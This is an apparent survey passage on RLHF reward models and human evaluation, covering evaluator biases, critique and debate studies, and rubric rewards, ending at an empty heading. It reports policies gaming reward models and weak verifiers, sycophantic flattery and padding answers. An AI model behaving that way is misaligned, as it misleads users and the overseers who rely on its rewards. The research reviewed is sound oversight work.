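To test whether a better reward model produces a better policy, Liu and colleagues trained two policies by reinforcement learning. The first, based on Meta's Llama model, averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before this training. It reached 40.9 with their best-performing standard reward model and 34.4 with an older one of 27 billion parameters. The second policy scored 52.3 with the newer reward model and 49.0 with the older one.

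RewardBench scores alone would have been misleading. The older reward model scored 94.3, slightly above the 93.4 of a new one with 4 billion parameters, but the Llama policy averaged 38.2 with the new one, nearly four points higher than with the old. The reward models' average scores over seven benchmarks correctly ranked the newer one higher, at 77.8 compared with 71.2. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher RewardBench score need not lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's particular weaknesses mattered more.

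*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their verdicts and had similar scores on three benchmarks. It used each to train the same policy under the same conditions. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks responses correctly. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still exaggerate some differences, and the size of the differences affects what the policy learns. A benchmark also can't contain every response that the policy produces in training. The result depends on the training setup as well, so *RewardBench 2* advises developers to use the top-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own project rather than simply download the model.

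A higher benchmark score may not come from better knowledge of human preferences. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* reports steady gains on both versions of RewardBench without any human labels, using pairs built from the beginnings and continuations of web documents, mostly about mathematics. Newer benchmarks are designed to track the trained policy's quality more closely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, both for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning.

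Careful checking seems to remove some known weaknesses that could be exploited in a reward model. On pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, the older 27-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 42.1% of the time, while the new 8-billion-parameter model did so 86.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that best-of-n results kept improving as n grew, with one exception. But that test had only 32 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a divergence of about 2.5 from the starting policy, and the decline in the gold-model experiments appeared only at much larger divergences.

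Programming allows a harder test, because researchers can run the policy's code and see whether it works. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy against several reward models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, an older reward model for code called AceCodeRM, and the paper's own CodeScaler models. RM-Bench, in the table, is a general benchmark for reward models. The last two columns give average scores on four programming benchmarks, where the policy averaged 25.0 before training.

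| Source of reward | RM-Bench | Best of 8 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 81.5 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 72.2 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Running unit tests | – | – | 37.0 |

The Skywork model beat AceCodeRM on the benchmark and was slightly better at choosing the best of eight programs, but the policy trained against it was clearly worse. The best-of-8 scores come from a different policy, so the columns can be compared only by the order of the reward models in each. In a longer run with more problems, training against the Skywork model failed, as responses became extremely long and the reward fell sharply.

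Part of the problem was how the training used the reward model. When Zhu and colleagues gave invalid code a reward of zero, the Skywork policy's average rose from 29.3 to about 32, still below the result with AceCodeRM. The Skywork model is also a general one, while the CodeScaler models learned from a similar policy's attempts at programming problems. A carefully checked general dataset evidently didn't make the reward model safe to optimise on this task, but the experiment doesn't show that checking the data was useless.

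Better labels did help within the task. For training, CodeScaler paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. Building the pairs from problems with weaker, automatically generated tests lowered the resulting policy's score on a set of competition problems from 16.0 to 11.6. Counting a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests also lowered the policy's average, from 38.6 to 37.9, probably because some of those programs contained real errors.

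## Experiments on evaluators and on ways to help them

Collecting more data doesn't correct a mistake that evaluators share, and a better reward model learns the mistake more exactly. Researchers have therefore studied which mistakes evaluators share, and whether closer supervision, expertise, better pay or help from AI would correct them. In many of the experiments, researchers show people responses with known faults and count how many they miss.

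### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of AI answers to see whether people would still notice factual errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for factual errors and other faults. Since tone might also affect how many errors the models made, the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. The figures below leave out answers in which the model declined the request.

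| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the reverse of the researchers' order. A reward model fitted to their marks would have learned that assertive answers were the most accurate, when the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains some of the real difference between the tones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they call their own marks only a useful estimate. But their bias would have to be very large to explain the elevenfold gap on the assertive answers.

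Even the errors that people noticed had little effect on their overall opinion. In a separate experiment, one group marked faults and another rated the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in the rating, and factual errors with a much smaller one. In the experiment on tone, assertive answers got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may sound more assertive. Llama 2, the model in that experiment trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the others when their answers were rated equal in quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

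Asking crowdworkers about each fault separately did not make their judgements fully independent. The researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers, apparently because they had already decided that the answers were bad.

### Agreement with the user

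Sycophancy is harder to measure than factual error, because agreeing with someone is only a fault when they are wrong. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model fitted to these features predicted the evaluators' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, although truthfulness also counted in a response's favour.

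No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But even a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24, and with β at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 11.

The same team also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. To get persuasive sycophantic replies, they had a model write 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. The reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from Anthropic, scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human evaluators without internet access also tended to prefer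 the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's false belief, and a person who holds the belief might be easier to flatter.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified from unjustified agreement with the user. A language model graded responses from three preference datasets for how far they agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, who picked the more helpful response. Chatbot Arena contains votes by the site's users, and Community Alignment sampled evaluators in five countries to study differences in values. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

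| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, evaluators favoured agreement more when the user was right about the facts than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these voters may pick the response they personally prefer, whereas evaluators for Community Alignment may have values more explicitly in mind. The researchers conclude that the evidence weakens the simple claim that people generally reward flattery. They add that justified agreement could still cause trouble if a model learns that agreeing with users earns reward.

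Other evidence suggests that sycophancy often begins before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each training stage on three sycophancy benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. One of the largest later increases came from a stage that used automatic rewards, which raised the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

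These three models were trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the study doesn't show what a long run of reinforcement learning against a reward model would do. Nor does it show whether evaluators reward flattery. A model that already flatters will produce many flattering answers that reinforcement learning can reinforce, but feedback that firmly penalised flattery should reduce it. Sharma and colleagues made this last point about Claude 2, which was sycophantic before reinforcement learning and remained so afterwards.

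### Length

Evaluators often prefer long answers, sometimes with good reason, because a longer answer can contain more information. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, ratings rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves. This preference can affect a policy much more than its size suggests. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three preference datasets and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, most of the gain in reward should have remained in this comparison.

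On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human judgements, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% on a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences and 53% on technical questions from StackExchange.

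The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models standing in for people and may themselves have favored longer answers. But length alone didn't determine their choices. When the researchers had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest, the results were longer than the length-trained policy's answers but won only 48% of the time. The penalty for drift may have helped the length-trained policy by discouraging it from reaching the target length with repetitive text.

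The bias towards longer answers comes mostly from the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. The original reward model had learned little about WebGPT answers apart from their length. More or better comparisons could correct that, but not the effect of an assertive tone, because in that case the judgements themselves were mistaken.

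### Working closely with evaluators

The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 show how a policy can learn a shortcut from its evaluators. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news. The researchers had told evaluators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but hadn't mentioned copying. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. Out of 30 of each kind, the researchers judged 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

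Accuracy doesn't fully explain the evaluators' choices. They preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied by a trivial program, to summaries written by people in 97% of cases for Reddit posts and 89% for news. They also slightly preferred the copied sentences to the trained models' summaries. An evaluator who mainly checks for copying can work quickly, and the researchers failed to detect and penalise this habit.

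The researchers hired evaluators through a data company, Scale AI, and explained the task with written instructions and about 100 worked examples. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the evaluators 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, so the evaluators' margin over chance was about three fifths of the researchers' own. The evaluators supplied judgements while the policy trained, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor evaluator's judgements by the time quality checks identified that person. The researchers later recommended collecting data in batches, which leaves time to check each batch before training on it.

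Stiennon and colleagues kept in much closer contact with their evaluators and eliminated this gap in agreement. Such contact seems to be a good way to teach evaluators the researchers' own standard. But if a confidently stated error fools the researchers, evaluators who have learned to judge as they do will probably accept it too, and the agreement rate will still be high.

### Expert evaluators

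Experts should miss fewer errors within their field, but they may disagree about what a good response is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice cases, the psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly it stated an AI's limits.

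The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Raters disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

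In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of their ratings. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and tended to pass those that could not. Another thought a safe but cold reply could fail badly if it made the person close the chat. The third emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. In 163 of the 170 cases where the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2.

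Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable. By the standard formula, with a pooled correlation of 0.269, the average of nine such raters would have a reliability of about 0.77, which counts as excellent. But as Jafari and colleagues point out, a stable average of incompatible standards may not match any psychiatrist's clinical judgement. A policy trained on that average would learn a compromise that none of them had proposed.

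These figures may overstate the problem for RLHF, because developers mostly collect comparisons, and a strict evaluator and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply. The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are similar in quality, even if the ratings are close, and here the ratings typically deviated by only about half a point. Some of the differences would still affect comparisons. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were nearly unrelated (0.05), so those two could easily prefer different replies.

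Raters may agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters applied the criteria with substantial agreement. These raters were apparently not clinicians, since the paper suggests using domain experts in future work. Their agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria cover everything a clinician would notice.

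Expert feedback doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise either. Baldo and colleagues used a counselling reward model that had learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists, and the training reward still kept rising while the benchmark score fell. The policy's style deteriorated more than its clinical content. Between its best point and the end of training, its benchmark score for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54, while its score for the quality of its communication as an AI fell from 3.29 to 2.52.

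An evaluator who judges one conversation at a time would miss some of those habits. Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies open that way, and a psychologist comparing two replies cannot tell whether they do. Developers would have to show evaluators many responses together or count such patterns automatically.

### Pay and hidden test questions

Evaluators who are paid by the item have an incentive to work quickly, because stopping to look up a fact lowers their hourly pay. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and the median payment came to more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In the experiment on tone, workers had to use that time to check both answers for seven kinds of fault and look up any factual claims that needed it. Liu and colleagues, whose evaluators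 could spend up to five minutes on a pair and had to search for factual claims, found human checking much more useful.

The usual safeguard is to mix in test questions whose answers the developers know, without telling evaluators which ones. Suppose there are 20, each with two possible answers, and an evaluator must get at least 15 right. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 99% chance. Developers can then remove the judgements of those who fail, or pay a bonus to those who do well.

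Such tests are good at catching careless evaluators, but they catch credulous ones only if the questions are designed for it. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues used answers written for other prompts as a disguised test, and crowdworkers rated them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. The researchers also recruited only people with perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs, but crowdworkers who met the same general standard still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. A test of credulity would need confident, well-written answers already known to be wrong, and preparing those takes much more work.

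Bonuses can also make a shared bias worse. If developers have no answer key and pay evaluators for agreeing with the majority, an evaluator who checks a confident claim and reports that it is false will lose the bonus whenever most of the others have accepted it. A sensible evaluator would then learn to predict the others' answers, which is much the same task the reward model performs. Developers can avoid this by paying for correct answers to well-chosen test questions, but only if someone knows those answers.

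### Critiques written by models

Nobody knows the answer in advance for ordinary responses, so developers have tried giving evaluators a second model that points out possible faults. When Cotra called for research on enhancing human feedback, she especially wanted projects in which non-experts would judge expert work, such as legal advice, medical advice or programming. Critiques suit these experiments because checking a specific criticism is often easier than finding the fault.

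Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to imitate human-written critiques of summaries that answered questions about a passage of text. Evaluators who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The researchers also asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries, and assisted evaluators found the planted flaws about 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But the models also seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not express as critiques, so a summary could be flawed even if the model did not criticise it.

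*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used RLHF to train a critic model, which OpenAI called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. Other contractors compared several critiques of the same code, considering whether each caught the bug and whether it included invented problems or trivial complaints. A reward model learned to predict these judgements, and the critic was trained against it. Because the bugs had been planted, the contractors knew what the critic should find and did not have to rely on how convincing it sounded.

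The trained critic caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier evaluators had rated flawless, even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

The critic also invented bugs, which could mislead evaluators into marking down correct code. Developers can adjust how many problems the critic reports, but a setting that catches more real bugs also produces more false alarms. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

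False alarms matter more as the policy improves. Suppose that 20 of every 100 programs contain a bug, and that a critic flags 80% of the faulty programs and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 16 true alarms and 8 false ones. If the policy improves until only 5 programs in 100 contain a bug, the same critic raises 4 true alarms and between 9 and 10 false ones. An evaluator who accepts every alarm would then penalise more good programs than bad ones, and one who tires of false alarms might start ignoring the critic.

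### Debate

A critic gives the evaluator only one side of the case. In a debate, two models or people defend different answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a judge decides who is right. Most experiments use reading comprehension because it is an easy way to give the debaters knowledge that the judge lacks. The debaters can read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate. Debaters can quote the story, and software checks the quotations, so the judge can trust the quoted words but still cannot tell what the debaters have left out.

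Early results were poor, as in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used debates of several turns, with people as both debaters and judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

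Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 76% and 48%. Much of this improvement must come from the quotations, since a judge who knows nothing about a story will learn something from almost any extract. Consultancy also provides quotations, so the difference between 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy in the study with human debaters is a better guide to what an opponent adds.

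*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant an answer to defend. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading comprehension, where the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information. So debate appears to be better at passing on evidence than at making up for weaker reasoning, though this may not hold when the judges are people.

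The robot hand falls somewhere between these cases. A debater who had seen the scene from another angle could have told the evaluators that the hand was empty, but they could not have checked this without a second recording. In the reading experiments, verified quotations provided that kind of check.

### Optimising against an evaluator who has help

Most of these experiments measure how well people judge a fixed set of responses, but RLHF training changes the responses to suit the evaluator. Assistance could raise evaluators' accuracy from 80% to 90% on ordinary responses and still leave one kind of wrong answer that they nearly always accept, which a policy might then learn to produce. None of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* or the debate studies above trained a policy on the assisted judgements to check whether its true reward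 kept rising.

Some experiments do apply some optimization pressure. The sycophantic replies that Sharma and colleagues showed to people were the best of 4,096, which corresponds to a divergence of about 7.3 from the model that wrote them. The replies were selected using a reward model rather than by the people themselves, who had no help evaluating them. When the best of 4,096 replies from a deliberately sycophantic model was chosen using a reward model that always ranked truthful replies highest, about 25% of the chosen replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% using Claude 2's reward model. The difference gives some idea of how much a better evaluator could reduce sycophancy on these questions.

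Khan and colleagues had each debater write several arguments and kept the one that a model of the judge rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that the side defending the truth gained more from the extra persuasiveness. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters to win. Language model judges became more accurate with the trained debaters, but the researchers found no such improvement when they trained consultants to persuade a judge with no opponent arguing against them.

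These are the most encouraging results for assisted evaluation, because optimisation improved the judgements. They still depend on a favourable setup in which one of the two answers is always correct and a debater is assigned to defend it. In ordinary training, by contrast, the policy proposes its own answer. If the opposing debater lacks the knowledge to refute that answer, or has the same blind spot because it comes from the same model, the judge will hear no effective objection.

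In a 2025 guide for researchers seeking grants, Open Philanthropy still listed as an open question when models trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores and how serious this problem is. The guide also suggested testing critique and debate on the assumption that the AIs involved are trying to sabotage them. One team would choose the hostile models' strategy, and the other would use critique or debate to get useful work done or at least catch the sabotage. This test is harsher than ordinary training, where a policy can find a weakness only by trying responses that exploit it.

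In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a policy on the same tasks, one on the judgements of people working alone and the other on the judgements of people assisted by a critic or a debate. They would need an independent measure of the true reward, and they would have to collect new judgements as each policy changed. Wen and colleagues have done the unassisted half of such an experiment, with evaluators under a time limit.

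A cheaper first step would be to give the same debates to many judges and check whether they make the same mistakes. If nearly all of them get the same questions wrong, a policy that learns to recognise those questions can win with a false answer almost every time they come up.

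## Richer feedback and rubrics under optimisation

A critic or a debate may help an evaluator reach the right verdict, but a comparison discards most of what the evaluator noticed. An evaluator who rejects a medical answer because of one wrong dose records only that the other answer was better. Developers have tried to record more of what evaluators notice by having them mark errors, give reasons or edit responses, and more recently by writing out criteria that another model can check.

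### Marked errors, reasons and edits

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked evaluators to highlight the faulty passages in long answers to factual questions and label each fault. The three labels were for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for false or unverifiable claims, and for missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each label. One scored each part of a sentence for relevance, another each sentence for factual accuracy, and the third the whole answer for completeness. They then trained the policy on a weighted sum of these scores, each applied to the text it described, whereas ordinary RLHF gives one score at the end of the answer.

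Human evaluators found fewer errors of every type in the resulting answers than in those of a policy trained on plain comparisons. The reward model for relevance gave higher scores to short answers and the one for completeness gave higher scores to long ones, so changing their relative weights made the answers longer or shorter. A single reward model that overrates length has no other model to offset that error.

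Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added two kinds of detail to ordinary comparisons. Evaluators recorded whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better, and they wrote down why. The most useful way to include the strength of a preference was to multiply each pair's contribution to the training loss by it:

loss = −m × log P(A over B)

Here A is the preferred response, P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and m is 1, 2 or 3. A "much better" pair therefore counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This weighting raised the reward model's score on RewardBench by about a point compared with training on wins and losses alone.

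Models that learned to write a justification before choosing scored lower than reward models trained only on the comparisons. This may be because people don't always know what swayed them, and evaluators who pick the same response may give quite different reasons. The evaluators' written reasons still made the dataset easier to inspect.

For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Nvidia had some evaluators write feedback on a response and others edit the response to follow it. It then trained one model to write feedback and another to make edits. When a user asks a question, a first model drafts an answer, the feedback model comments on it, and the editing model revises it. This system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, slightly higher than DeepSeek's much larger R1, which scored 92.3. The system's score rose as it wrote more drafts, comments and edits per question, so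 the result reflects extra computation as well as richer data. The result doesn't show whether edits would make a better training reward than plain comparisons.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each judged met or not met. During training a language model called the verifier does the judging. Some criteria describe what a response should contain and others describe what it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

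reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a patient asks how to treat an infection, and the rubric has three criteria. Naming the drug and the dose is worth 5 points, listing the symptoms that need urgent care is worth 3, and avoiding any advice to stop other medication is worth 2. A response names the drug but not the dose, lists the symptoms and gives no advice about other medication. A lenient verifier gives full points on the first criterion for the name alone and awards 10/10, or 1.0. A strict verifier gives no points for the name alone and awards 5/10, or 0.5.

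A response that also gave the dose would score 1.0 with either verifier. So including the dose increases the policy's reward only with the strict verifier.

Suppose the response also falsely claims that the drug is safe to take with alcohol. No criterion covers alcohol, so neither verifier deducts points. A stricter verifier can catch the missing dose, but penalising the false claim requires a different rubric or reward.

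In training, the policy usually writes a group of responses to each prompt, often 16, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Experts can write the rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. But language models wrote the criteria in RubricHub, the collection that most of the experiments below used for training. A model-written rubric is richer than a comparison, but it may not contain any new human judgement.

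Rubrics have done well against reward models. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues turned instructions into checklists and used the checklist scores to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy improved on all five of their benchmarks, and none of the other methods they tried achieved this.

### Training against a weak or a strong verifier

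Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy four times to find out how much of a rising rubric score reflects real improvement. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Developers often choose verifiers like the weak one, partly because the strong one costs much more to run.

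A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses as the verifier, but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but not at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it, and weighted each by the points it was worth.

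| Subject and verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

Some new credits would be wrong even if the policy exploited nothing, because a verifier may reject a borderline criterion at one check and accept it at the next. The rise under the weak verifier is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the level. The rise also doesn't seem to be limited to small models. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters started near the same 39% and rose by about 25 points.

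Scores on HealthBench, which a different model graded, followed the same pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the verifier's own score kept rising. With the strong verifier, the policy reached 0.319 after 350 steps and ended at 0.316. Even the weak verifier produced a policy that met more of the physicians' criteria than the untrained model did, but it stopped being a useful guide less than halfway through training.

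The researchers had language models sort 53,447 cases where the verifier wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36.0% of them, the response met only some of a criterion's several requirements, for example by naming a drug without its dose. In 34.6%, the verifier treated something implied as stated, for example by crediting an explanation when the response gave only a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or any text on the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly identical for both and barely changed during training.

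Developers can't easily afford to run three frontier models at every check, so the team also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak verifier's score didn't show when to stop. This check uses the same rubric as training, so it can't detect problems the rubric leaves out.

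### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions in the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. They showed the panel of judge models pairs of answers, one from the trained policy and one from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

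| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Of the total weight of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% rewarded a response for containing something and 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include. The trained policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of those for being correct or leaving things out, down from 51.6%. The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

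Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the criteria for including content contained more false claims, but mostly because they contained more claims overall. The share of false claims hardly changed with the rubric score. Whether the longer answers are worse therefore depends on how much a reader minds the extra errors and padding compared with how much they value the extra facts.

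*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* argues that adding up the points is part of the problem, because easy criteria can make up for a hard one that the policy misses. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore raise its reward substantially by replacing the advice with a technical term.

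They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in the usual way. Its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral to a doctor should not be buried in the text.

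Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the response met all of them, with their wording unchanged, raised the score on the main decision to 34.9. A fuller version, which rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels its credit, reached 36.8 and also scored higher on the ordinary criteria (35.0). Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped (27.1). The way the points are combined therefore accounts for roughly a third of the damage, and even the repaired policy remained well below the untrained model on the main decision. Grouping also has a drawback, because the verifier must check several requirements together. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common error was accepting a response that met only part of a compound requirement.

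The reversal in medicine doesn't hold in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judge models compare answers from the trained and untrained policies without a rubric. In medicine both judges preferred the untrained policy, one in about 66% of pairs and the other in about 94%. In writing both almost always preferred the trained policy, and in dialogue they leaned the same way. In science one judge preferred the untrained policy in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so that result reflects differences between the judges more than the quality of the answers.

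### Repairing the rubric or the reward

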